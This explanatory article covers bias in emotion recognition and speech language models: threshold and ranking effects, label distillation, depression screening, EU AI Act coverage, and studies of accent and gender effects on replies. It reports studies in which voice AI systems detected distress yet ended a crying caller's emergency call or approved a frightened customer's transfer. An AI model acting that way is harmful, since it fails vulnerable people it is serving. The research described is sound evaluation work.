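A downstream system may receive a recogniser's representation, a score such as 0.7 for anger, or just the label "angry". The recogniser computes the score from the representation and the label from the score. With A for the speaker's group, X for the recording, Z for the representation, S for the score and Ŷ for the label, the sequence is

A → X → Z → S → Ŷ

A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then guarantees that

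I(A; X) ≥ I(A; Z) ≥ I(A; S) ≥ I(A; Ŷ)

Here I(A; Z) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about the speaker's group. With two equally common groups, its maximum is 1 bit, which means Z identifies the group with certainty.

Suppose a recogniser wrongly reports anger in 25% of calm calls in dialect 1 and 60% of those in dialect 2. If the dialects are equally common, the label of one calm call carries only 0.09 bits of information about dialect, and someone guessing the dialect from that label would be right 67.5% of the time. Reducing a voice to a single label therefore discards most of the information about dialect, but the error rates for the two dialects still differ by 35 percentage points.

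The inequality applies to one set of recordings at a time, so a company can still learn more about a customer's dialect by collecting more recordings, even if it sees only the emotion labels. If a customer makes 20 calm calls, the recogniser will wrongly label about five of them angry for a speaker of dialect 1 and about 12 for a speaker of dialect 2. If errors on different calls are independent, guessing "dialect 2" whenever nine or more calls are labelled angry would be right 95% of the time.

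Each step can also lose information about emotion. A company that receives only labels can't tell which reports of anger are false unless it can check them against something else, such as the recordings. A system that receives the whole representation has more information, but it can also respond to the voice itself, as some spoken assistants do.

### A threshold that triggers an action

Many systems act when a score passes a threshold, for example by alerting a supervisor. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it can make the remaining ones more unevenly divided between groups. The table extends the earlier example, in which scores for recordings without anger averaged 0 in one group and 0.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both.

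| Threshold | False alarms, average 0 | False alarms, average 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 |

At a threshold of 3, the two groups' false-alarm rates differ by only half a percentage point, but if both groups make the same number of calm calls, 82% of the false alarms come from one group. A company that reserves an alarm for extreme cases should therefore check who sets it off, even if false alarms are rare.

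The same gap in error rates between groups can favour a group in one product and disadvantage it in another, depending on what the product does with the output. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a call centre that uses signs of anger in a customer's voice to decide when to transfer the call to a human agent. A false alarm gets a calm caller to a person sooner, while a missed detection leaves an angry caller with the machine. In another of the Commission's examples, concert organisers use cameras and microphones to detect an aggressive mood and send more security staff to that part of the audience. In that case, a false alarm is the more worrying error for the people concerned.

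### A score that ranks people

As an illustration, imagine a call centre that grades its agents by how often their callers sound angry. Its recogniser has the false anger rates given above, 25% for dialect 1 and 60% for dialect 2. Dorn and colleagues measured these rates for SpanEmo on tweets in General American English and African American English, and rates on real calls could differ. If a share w of an agent's callers speak dialect 2, the agent's false anger rate is

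r = 0.25(1 − w) + 0.60w = 0.25 + 0.35w

The system wrongly counts 28.5% of calm calls against an agent as angry when 10% of the agent's callers speak dialect 2, and 42.5% when half do. This difference is unrelated to how the agents treat people.

Bias in the recogniser can reverse the ranking of two agents whose callers speak different dialects. Suppose the recogniser catches 80% of real anger in both dialects, and the second agent makes only half as many callers angry. The second agent can still be recorded as having more angry callers if the recogniser mislabels enough of that agent's calm callers as angry.

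| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Callers who speak dialect 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Calls with real anger | 20% | 10% |
| Real anger reported, as a share of all calls | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| False anger reported, as a share of all calls | 22.8% | 38.3% |
| All anger reported | 38.8% | 46.3% |

Agent 2 gets the worse grade despite doing the better job, and grading more calls would not help. With 50 calm calls each, agent 2 gets more false reports of anger about nine times out of ten. With 500 each, this happens almost always. Averaging over more calls removes the random errors but not the bias, so the ranking becomes more stable but no more accurate.

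The recogniser can disadvantage agents without analysing their voices. An audit that compared agents by their own gender or dialect might miss this, because the disadvantage depends on which callers they serve.

The company could correct the grades if it knew the callers' dialects and the recogniser's error rates. Let F be the share of an agent's calls with reported anger, T the true positive rate and a the share with real anger. Then

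F = aT + (1 − a)r, so a = (F − r)/(T − r)

For the two agents, this gives the correct 20% and 10%. It assumes that speakers of both dialects are equally likely to get angry with a given agent, and it corrects only the averages, not the labels on individual calls. Researchers who compare groups using machine labels face the same kind of distortion. Smirnov and colleagues' bias attribution factor measures it.

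### Labels that train another model

A company might also use a large recogniser to label thousands of calls and then train a smaller, cheaper one on those labels. The smaller recogniser learns to predict the large one's labels, including the wrong ones.

A model trained on an older model's labels can also exaggerate the older model's biases. Suppose the old model labels 25% of calm calls in dialect 1 "angry" and 60% of those in dialect 2, and the new model can detect the dialect but none of the other details that swayed the old one. Its best estimates of the probability of an "angry" label are 0.25 for dialect 1 and 0.60 for dialect 2. If it reports anger above 0.5, it will label none of the dialect 1 calls angry and all of the dialect 2 calls. Passing on probabilities instead of labels would avoid this exaggeration, though not the original bias.

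If the new model could not detect dialect, and equal numbers of these calls came from each dialect, it would estimate 42.5% for every call and report no anger in any of them. Hiding dialect would help here because the labels are wrong. It would make the results worse for a phrase like "You're a fool" if the labels correctly reflected the phrase's different meanings in the two dialects.

Testing the new model against more of the old model's labels can't expose the inherited errors, because a perfect copy of the old model would score 100% for both dialects. To find them, the company would need labels from people who understand both dialects, or reports from the callers themselves.

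### Call centres and job interviews

The Commission's draft lists purposes for analysing customers' voices in call centres, including measuring satisfaction, solving problems and improving customer service. These examples explain a legal category and do not document particular companies' systems.

Tests have found errors that would matter in a call centre. Gorrostieta and colleagues, for example, got poorer results for women's voices. Such errors may make some callers wait longer or cost some agents a bonus, but this is still a prediction.

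A call centre could test that prediction by switching on automatic transfers for a random half of its calls. If the system helps men more than women, waiting times or complaints should improve more for men. Grades for agents need a different check, in which people who don't know the machine's scores listen to a sample of each agent's calls.

The evidence on job interviews concerns speech transcription rather than emotion recognition. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* cites a 2025 finding by Hickman and colleagues that commercial software transcribes second-language speakers less accurately than first-language speakers in automatically scored interviews. The survey lists this under hiring discrimination, but a less accurate transcript doesn't necessarily lower a candidate's score, and a lower score may not lead to rejection.

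Transcription errors could affect a text emotion recogniser. If the software drops "not" from an applicant's statement "I was not nervous", even a text recogniser that made no errors of its own would detect the nervousness the applicant had denied. If such transcription errors were more frequent for second-language speakers, the emotion outputs would be wrong more often for them, even if the text recogniser had no bias of its own.

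Studies of automated spoken English tests come closer to measuring harm. In studies cited by the survey, test takers' first languages affected their scores, which could make it harder for some to reach the mark a university requires. The bias is in the score the university uses, although that score measures language proficiency, not emotion.

### Mental health screening

Depression is a medical condition rather than a momentary emotion, but screening tools often look for signs similar to those used in emotion recognition, such as negative words or a flat voice. In 2024, Rai and colleagues reported that these signs can depend on race. According to De Freitas's summary in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (2024), depression could be predicted from the Facebook posts of White people in the sample but not from those of Black people. One marker was the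 word "I". *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, a study of young adults, notes that its use on social media was associated with depression in White but not Black individuals.

A screening tool that relied on markers linked to depression in only one group would fail in the other group at any threshold. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people in each of two groups are depressed. In group A, the tool flags 60 of the 100 depressed people and 135 of the 900 others. In group B, its score is unrelated to depression, so it flags the same share of both, say 20%, or 20 depressed people and 180 others. A different threshold would change that share, but the tool would still flag depressed people in group B no more often than anyone else.

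| | Group A | Group B | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed, flagged | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Not depressed, flagged | 135 | 180 | 540 |
| Flagged people who are depressed | 31% | 10% | 10% |

In group B, the tool does no better than picking people at random. Lowering the threshold until it finds 60% of the depressed people achieves equal opportunity, but it also flags 60% of everyone in the group. Adversarial removal of race wouldn't help either, because by the data processing inequality, a model can't recover information about depression that its input doesn't contain.

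De Freitas reports that Rai and colleagues' main explanation is that depression may not show in Black people's language. De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, thinks the setting may be responsible instead. Social media posts are public, and many people hide mental illness for fear of being judged. Racism may give Black people additional reasons to hide it. Posts also give a model little context. If the setting is responsible, the same people might express depression clearly in a private conversation.

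The young adult study offers some indirect support for this objection. It found that depressive symptoms were associated with the language of people's negative autobiographical stories but not their positive ones, so whether a marker appears can depend on the setting or topic. It does not show that the racial difference would disappear in a private setting. Under either explanation, the tool fails for a company that screens public posts. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a clinic that analyses therapy sessions, and only a test on therapy sessions can show which is correct.

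Studies in other languages also cast doubt on "I" as a general marker of depression. In *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, Korean speakers with more severe depression used more words about death, health and negative emotions, but not significantly more first-person singular pronouns. The researchers note that Korean speakers often omit pronouns, and that everyone in the sample already had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* also found that these pronouns mattered little. Depressed users often left out the subject of a sentence, and Chinese writers also use first-person singular pronouns to express closeness to the reader. A tool developed on English text could therefore miss depression in people whose language lets them omit pronouns.

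Yeh and colleagues' depression study suggests that a voice-based screening tool tested on familiar voices may be nearly useless for new patients. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* reports that medical dictation software makes more errors with accented speech, and that its errors include wrong drug names and doses. The survey says these errors could harm patients, which is a plausible prediction.

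### Which uses European law covers

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5(1)(f), quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*).

The Commission's guidelines on this ban cover recruitment and probation as well as existing employees, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. An employer may not use voice analysis to infer that an employee is angry with a customer. But inferring that the customer is angry falls outside the ban, as the law firm CMS explains in *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. The invented call centre could therefore avoid the ban by analysing only the callers' voices,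 even though its grades affect the agents.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. This excludes most text. CMS lists inferring emotions from written text among the uses that the workplace ban doesn't cover. Typing rhythm does count as biometric data, so the law treats it differently from what an employee writes. A system that transcribes a call and analyses only the words is harder to classify, because the input is a voice but the inference depends on the text.

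Under the Commission's draft, detecting that someone is shouting or whispering is not emotion recognition, but inferring anger from a raised voice is. A developer can't avoid the rules by calling the result an "angry attitude". Pain and fatigue count as physical states rather than emotions, and detecting that a person is sick is also excluded. A tool that only detects depression might therefore fall outside the definition, but a smartwatch that recognises sadness from the wearer's voice and heart rate is covered.

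The table summarises how the rules on emotion recognition apply to some common uses.

| Use | Workplace and education ban | High-risk as emotion recognition | Duty to inform people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring an employee's or job applicant's emotions from voice | Yes, except for medical or safety reasons | Yes, if an exception applies | Yes, if an exception applies |
| Inferring a customer's emotions from voice | No | Yes | Yes |
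| Inferring emotions from written text alone | No | No | No |
| Detecting a raised voice without inferring emotion | No | No | No |

A text system can still be high-risk under the Act if it is used to select job applicants or evaluate workers.

The duty to inform people took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that whoever uses an emotion recognition system must tell everyone exposed to it, including children, no later than their first exposure. This applies whether the system analyses a call live or from a recording. Some law enforcement uses are exempt. The notice need not explain why the system is used, although data protection law may require this. Uses that are otherwise unlawful remain so even if people are notified.

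The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the other duties for high-risk systems. It moved the date for emotion recognition from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption does not apply to the workplace ban, but it could let a private call centre keep using an older recogniser with a large error gap.

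### What the law requires about leakage and error gaps

From December 2027, developers of new high-risk systems will have to examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. These duties are in Article 10, and the European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the amended text. The article emphasises cases in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as when one recogniser's labels train the next.

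Article 10 doesn't limit what a probe may recover from a representation, so an encoder could reveal gender perfectly and still comply. This is defensible because leakage doesn't reliably predict unequal errors, but it means the article offers little direct protection to someone worried about what a representation reveals. Data protection law is more relevant to that concern.

The article also does not set a maximum error gap or choose between demographic parity and equalised odds. A developer whose recogniser has false anger rates of 25% and 60% for two groups would have to investigate and act if the difference could lead to discrimination. Under *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe its performance for specific groups "when appropriate". A customer may therefore receive accuracy figures by gender or dialect,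 but the wording does not make clear when a developer must provide them.

Technical standards could make these duties more precise. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems, on how companies manage quality, had been published by then. The rest were still in development.

Measuring an error gap between groups requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and the law restricts some of this data. It specially protects data on ethnic origin and health, but not on age or gender. A new provision, Article 4a, lets developers and users of AI systems process specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also delete the protected data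 once they have corrected the bias, and they may not give other parties access to it, which could make outside audits harder. The provision explicitly places no obligation to look for bias on companies that only use a high-risk system or on developers of other systems.

Further rules apply to systems that guess a caller's group from the voice. Sorting people by age or gender this way does not in itself make a system high-risk, according to the Commission's draft, but the system's user must generally inform those people. A system that infers ethnic origin is high-risk, and the Act prohibits categorising individuals by race from their biometric data. The invented call centre could correct its agents' grades if it knew its callers' dialects, but it could not lawfully use a voice classifier that guessed their race instead.

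## Spoken assistants that respond to the voice itself

Older spoken assistants turn speech into text and answer the text, so two speakers get the same answer if their transcripts match. Speech language models work from the recording itself, so the speaker's emotion and identity can together affect the reply without the model producing an emotion label that an auditor could check. In controlled studies, changing only the voice changes many of these models' replies, though the size of the effect varies widely between models and tasks. Few of these studies show whether the replies change because the model misreads the speaker's emotion.

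### Why the cause is harder to find

With X for the recording, T for the transcript and R for the reply, the older design, called a cascade, is

X → T → R

A company that wanted a cascade to respond to emotion had to add a separate recogniser, so that R depended on T and on an emotion label. An auditor could compare that label with raters' judgements for each group, and the company could correct it. A speech language model instead computes

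X → Z → R

where the representation Z mixes the words, the delivery and the speaker's voice.

If a man and a woman both say "My parcel still hasn't arrived" and the assistant offers the man a refund and the woman general advice, it may have misheard a word, detected anger in only one voice, responded to gender directly, or varied its answer at random. Rebalancing the emotion labels in the training data would help only if the difference came from detecting anger. He, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs and concluded that processing speech directly creates risks of identity inference, biased decisions and emotion detection.

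*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) gave eight speech language models each question in four versions, as speech or as a transcript, and with or without a written note of the speaker's gender or age group. Comparing the answers is one way to narrow down why they differ. If adding the note to the transcript changes the answer, the underlying language model links the group to the answer. If the recording changes the answer further, the voice has a separate effect.

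### How much of the voice reaches the reply

Some speaker information is lost before the model generates an answer. In many designs, an adapter converts the speech encoder's output into a format the language model can use. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) probed two translation systems for speaker gender before and after this step. The probe's average F1 score fell from 90 to 61 in one system and from 68 to 54 in the other, where 50 is about chance. Probing only the encoder would have greatly overstated the leakage into later stages.

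Sepanta and Brutti (2026), in *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, tested several stages of the pipeline for leakage of emotion, age, gender, accent and identity, then tried to mask chosen attributes. How much leaked and how well masking worked depended on the stage and the attribute. Masking gender at one stage therefore may not hide accent, or hide gender at other stages.

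Information can also reach the language model without affecting its answers. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech language models with cascades built on the same language models. On news topics, agreement between Ultravox and its cascade was 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For emotions in clips from *Friends*, it was 0.52. Probes could still recover pitch and loudness from Ultravox's last layers, but erasing them lowered its emotion accuracy by only three percentage points. The same erasure lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy by 18 points. Erasing a larger set of random directions lowered both models' accuracy by more than 20 points, so Billa advises caution about these emotion results.

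Commercial systems can detect an emotion and still fail to act on it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on calls where the caller's words and tone of voice called for opposite actions. Acting as emergency dispatchers, the systems ended the call with a crying caller who insisted that nothing was wrong in all 20 runs. Acting as bank officers, they approved a transfer by an audibly frightened customer in 19 of 20 runs. Yet three of the four reliably identified the distress or fear when asked about the same opening clips.

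Telling the systems to consider the caller's delivery as well as the words helped in the bank scenario, where they then escalated 15 of the 20 frightened calls. The same instruction kept the dispatcher on the line in only one of 20 runs. The calls used synthetic voices and very few scripts, but the gap between what the systems detected and what they did is large.

A model's description of what it hears is therefore a poor guide to what shapes its reply. The opposite mismatch also occurs in the accent study described next, where three models could hardly name any speaker's accent, but replies to some accents were less helpful.

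### Less helpful answers to some accents

*The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) used voice cloning to ask 40 questions in six English accents, each with a male-sounding and a female-sounding voice. Every question came with and without hesitations, for a total of 960 recordings. Three models answered each recording, and another language model, given no information about the speaker, judged the 2,880 replies.

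Helpfulness ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 did not differ significantly across accents overall. But in direct comparisons of two replies to the same question, replies to Eastern European voices won 142 times and lost 192 times, excluding ties (p = 0.007). The replies were about equally polite, and the unhelpful ones were mostly short and generic.

The p-value is somewhat too low because it comes from the worst of six accents, and correcting for six possible choices raises it to about 0.04. The same reply also appears in several comparisons, so the 334 results are not independent. Rankings by eighteen human judges provide better support. The judges ranked replies to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly below replies to American voices. They ranked replies to Indian English voices highest, so the pattern is not a simple preference for native speakers.

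Misheard words could explain part of the gap. One model, LFM2-Audio, had a word error rate of 57% for Eastern European voices, which received its least helpful replies, and 15% for southern British voices, which received its most helpful. Some of those errors occurred because the model answered the question instead of transcribing it. The other two models transcribed all six accents about equally well. Qwen3-Omni, the most capable of the three, produced only four of the 879 low-rated replies.

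Each combination of accent and gender came from a single cloned speaker, so the number of voices limits the conclusions more than the number of replies does. The Eastern European female voice received the lowest average score, 3.15, compared with 3.62 for the southern British female voice. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of accent from the effects of the particular speaker or flaws in the cloning.

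### Open-ended replies to real speakers

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, avoided that problem by using recordings of real people. Twelve models heard CREMA-D clips, in which men and women speak the same sentences, and carried out tasks such as suggesting hobbies or profiling a shopper. Another model extracted the occupations, hobbies and other attributes from the replies. With p(v) for the share of replies that contain attribute value v, the bias score for men and women comes to

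100 × ½ Σ |p_women(v) − p_men(v)|

A score of 0 means identical distributions and 100 means no overlap. For hobbies, the scores ranged from 2 for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to 46 for DeSTA. DeSTA suggested cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men. By Lin and colleagues' formula, a score of 46 means the two distributions overlap by 54%, though they describe it as barely any overlap. Someone who saw one of DeSTA's suggested hobbies could guess the speaker's gender correctly about 73% of the time.

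Gender had a statistically significant effect in 53 of the 60 combinations of model and task. Accent, tested on 406 other speakers, had a significant effect in 19. Each of those speakers contributed only one clip, so the accent scores are noisier, and their averages look misleadingly similar to those for gender.

The scores were lowest when a model reviewed a job candidate, averaging about 2 for both gender and accent. The accent test compared only speakers of different foreign languages with one another, so its low score does not rule out an advantage for native speakers. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a University of Washington study that found such an advantage. Google and OpenAI models scored American and British speakers above Chinese and Nigerian speakers who read the same script.

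### Recognising gender and stereotyping it

A model can't respond differently to men's and women's voices if it can't tell them apart. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, gave eight models 1,370 clips, matched so that men and women said the same things. For each clip, the models chose between two descriptions of the speaker, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant" or "logical" and "emotional". Models that recognised gender poorly showed almost no bias, while those that recognised it well tended to choose the stereotypical description. This resembles the earlier finding that an emotion recogniser can look fair because it is guessing.

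Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest bias, with a log odds ratio of 0.63 for occupations. That would correspond, for example, to choosing the male-stereotyped job for 58% of men and 42% of women. When the model received the same words as text, with a typical man's or woman's name attached, the log odds ratio was 0.23. Holtermann and colleagues conclude that voice amplifies discrimination. But the comparison depends on how strongly a name at the start of a text influences a model, so part of the increase may come from voice being a stronger gender cue than a name.

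Lowering the pitch of the highest voices made the models describe them much as they described naturally low ones. This is good evidence that pitch affects the answers. But pitch also conveys emotion, so lowering it would be an awkward remedy for an assistant that should respond to emotion.

Some apparent stereotyping doesn't depend on the voice. If a model chooses the female-stereotyped answer 60% of the time for everyone, 60% of women and 40% of men get an answer that matches the stereotype for their gender. Ambilduke and colleagues found a slight pattern of this kind in some models that had only a transcript and no information about the speaker.

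*Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models* (Choi, Seol and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite preference in LLaMA-Omni models. The smallest one chose the male-stereotyped answer about 81% of the time, averaged over men's and women's voices. Its underlying language model did so about 36% of the time when given the same questions as text. Five of the six models had a significant male preference. Making the voices gender-neutral changed little, as one would expect if the preference did not come from the speaker's voice.

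Choi and colleagues attribute the preference to Whisper, the speech encoder that all six models share. However, the models had also been trained further to answer spoken questions, and that training could have created the preference. An experiment that changed only the encoder could separate the two explanations.

### Voices that continue a sentence

Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues (2025), in *Speak Your Mind*, studied models that continue a spoken sentence in the same voice. They made each prompt in male and female voices and in ordinary, breathy and creaky versions. Gender affected the content of the continuations in only one model, VAE-GSLM, which was also the only one that reproduced distinct speakers reasonably well. In that model, gender affected how coherent the continuation was, whether its sentiment matched the prompt, and how capable the speaker seemed.

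Breathiness and creakiness had no significant effect on the words, perhaps because the models reproduced these voice qualities so poorly. The continuations drifted back towards an ordinary voice, more strongly for women. Since voice quality helps to convey emotion, this drift could flatten women's expression more than men's. However, nobody asked listeners what emotion they heard.

### Linking the emotion to the reply

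*Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* tests both emotion prediction and replies, using written personas instead of voices. Each of its 315 personas specifies one or more of culture, gender and age group. Four language models read 300 accounts of emotional events. In one task, they predicted the emotion, with any word that named it hidden. In the other, they wrote a reply, which the researchers scored for warmth, understanding of the situation, and exploring feelings the person had not mentioned.

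All four models predicted less intense emotion and gave less empathetic replies for personas from Confucian cultures than for personas with any other attribute. The effects of persona details were not additive. Telling Llama 3 70B only that the user was 55 or older reduced its exploration of feelings by 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.003 when the persona also included other details.

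These parallel results do not show that weaker emotion predictions caused less empathetic replies. The models were given the emotion words when they wrote their replies, so they often did not have to infer the emotion. Their free-form predictions also matched the reported emotion only 12% to 18% of the time, so a persona may often have changed one wrong answer to another.

The table shows what each study would need in order to connect inferred emotion with unequal replies.

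| Study | What it measures | What would make the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues (2026) | Helpfulness of replies | The emotion each model infers from each cloned voice |
| Lin and colleagues | Traits and suggestions in replies | Gender gaps for each emotion the actors performed |
| Holtermann and colleagues | Descriptions of the speaker | Inferred emotion before and after the change in pitch |
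| Choi and colleagues | Choice between stereotyped answers | The same questions in calm and emotional voices |
| Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues (2025) | Words and voice of continuations | Listeners' emotion ratings of prompts and continuations |
| *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* | Emotion prediction and replies | A comparison of both for the same event, using voices |
| Bartelds and colleagues | Emotion detection and actions | Callers with different accents, ages and genders |

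The last study comes closest, because it records both what a system detects and what it then does. A researcher could repeat its calls with many speakers from each group and add a condition in which the prompt correctly states the caller's emotion. If the gap between groups narrowed, misread emotion would be a likely cause of the gap. If the gap stayed the same even though the stated emotion influenced the system's actions, the system would probably be responding to something else in the voice.

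### When a different answer is warranted

Adapting to a speaker can be useful, since a child and an adult who ask why the sky is blue may need different explanations. Ambilduke and colleagues therefore count adaptation to age or gender as desirable, but only when the user explicitly asks for it. Most of the eight models fell short of this standard because they adapted little when asked to use the voice and gave stereotyped answers when nobody had asked them to adapt. Stating the speaker's group in writing improved the adaptation but also strengthened the stereotypes.

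Translation is a difficult case for this rule because grammar can require marking the user's gender even when the user never mentioned it. In French, "I was born" becomes "je suis né" for a man and "je suis née" for a woman. Fucci and colleagues measured how often three systems chose the right form for speakers whose pronouns were known. The figures are averages over French, Italian and Spanish.

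| System | Gender probe, F1 | Correct for women | Correct for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | 54 | 14% | 90% |
| ZeroSwot | 61 | 51% | 75% |
| Conventional encoder-decoder | 95 | 79% | 92% |

Here leakage helps women, because the systems that lost gender information defaulted to masculine forms. Three systems are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in many other ways, but removing gender from the representation would clearly not have made the translation neutral. In Mandarin, the spoken pronoun *tā* has no gender but its written forms do, and the models in *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) similarly defaulted to the masculine one.

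Using the voice has its own cost, because it misgenders people whose voices do not match the system's expectations. If a correct guess brings a benefit b and a wrong one does harm c, guessing with probability p of being right is better than not guessing only when

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong guess does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system must be right more than 75% of the time to do more good than harm. Current systems can fall far short. When Bartelds and colleagues had older-sounding adult voices read lines written for a young child, GPT Realtime 2 estimated a child's age in all 40 runs. An assistant that simplified its answers on that basis would talk down to adults. With a saved preference, the assistant would not need to guess age or grammatical gender.

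Emotion needs a different rule, since a frightened caller can't be expected to ask a bank to notice the fear. A reasonable standard is that the reply may depend on the words and the speaker's emotion, but people who say the same thing in the same emotional state should have the same chance of getting a given reply, whatever their group. With W for the words, E for the emotion and A for the group, this means

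P(R | W, E, A) = P(R | W, E)

with exceptions where the user requests adaptation or the facts require it, as in a medical question that depends on sex.

E has to be the speaker's actual emotion, as far as anyone can establish it. Suppose an assistant transfers to a person every caller it classifies as distressed, but it detects distress in 80% of distressed women and only 60% of distressed men. Distressed men are then 20 percentage points less likely to reach a person. A test that used the assistant's own classifications as E would not show this gap, because the assistant transfers every caller it classifies as distressed, whether man or woman.

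Even accurate adaptation may be unwelcome if users don't know about it. In a survey of 1,000 Americans by Holtermann and colleagues, 43.6% said they would avoid a voice assistant that inferred attributes such as gender or ethnicity to shape its responses. People who had never used a chatbot were the most concerned, though some of them might otherwise benefit most from speaking instead of typing.
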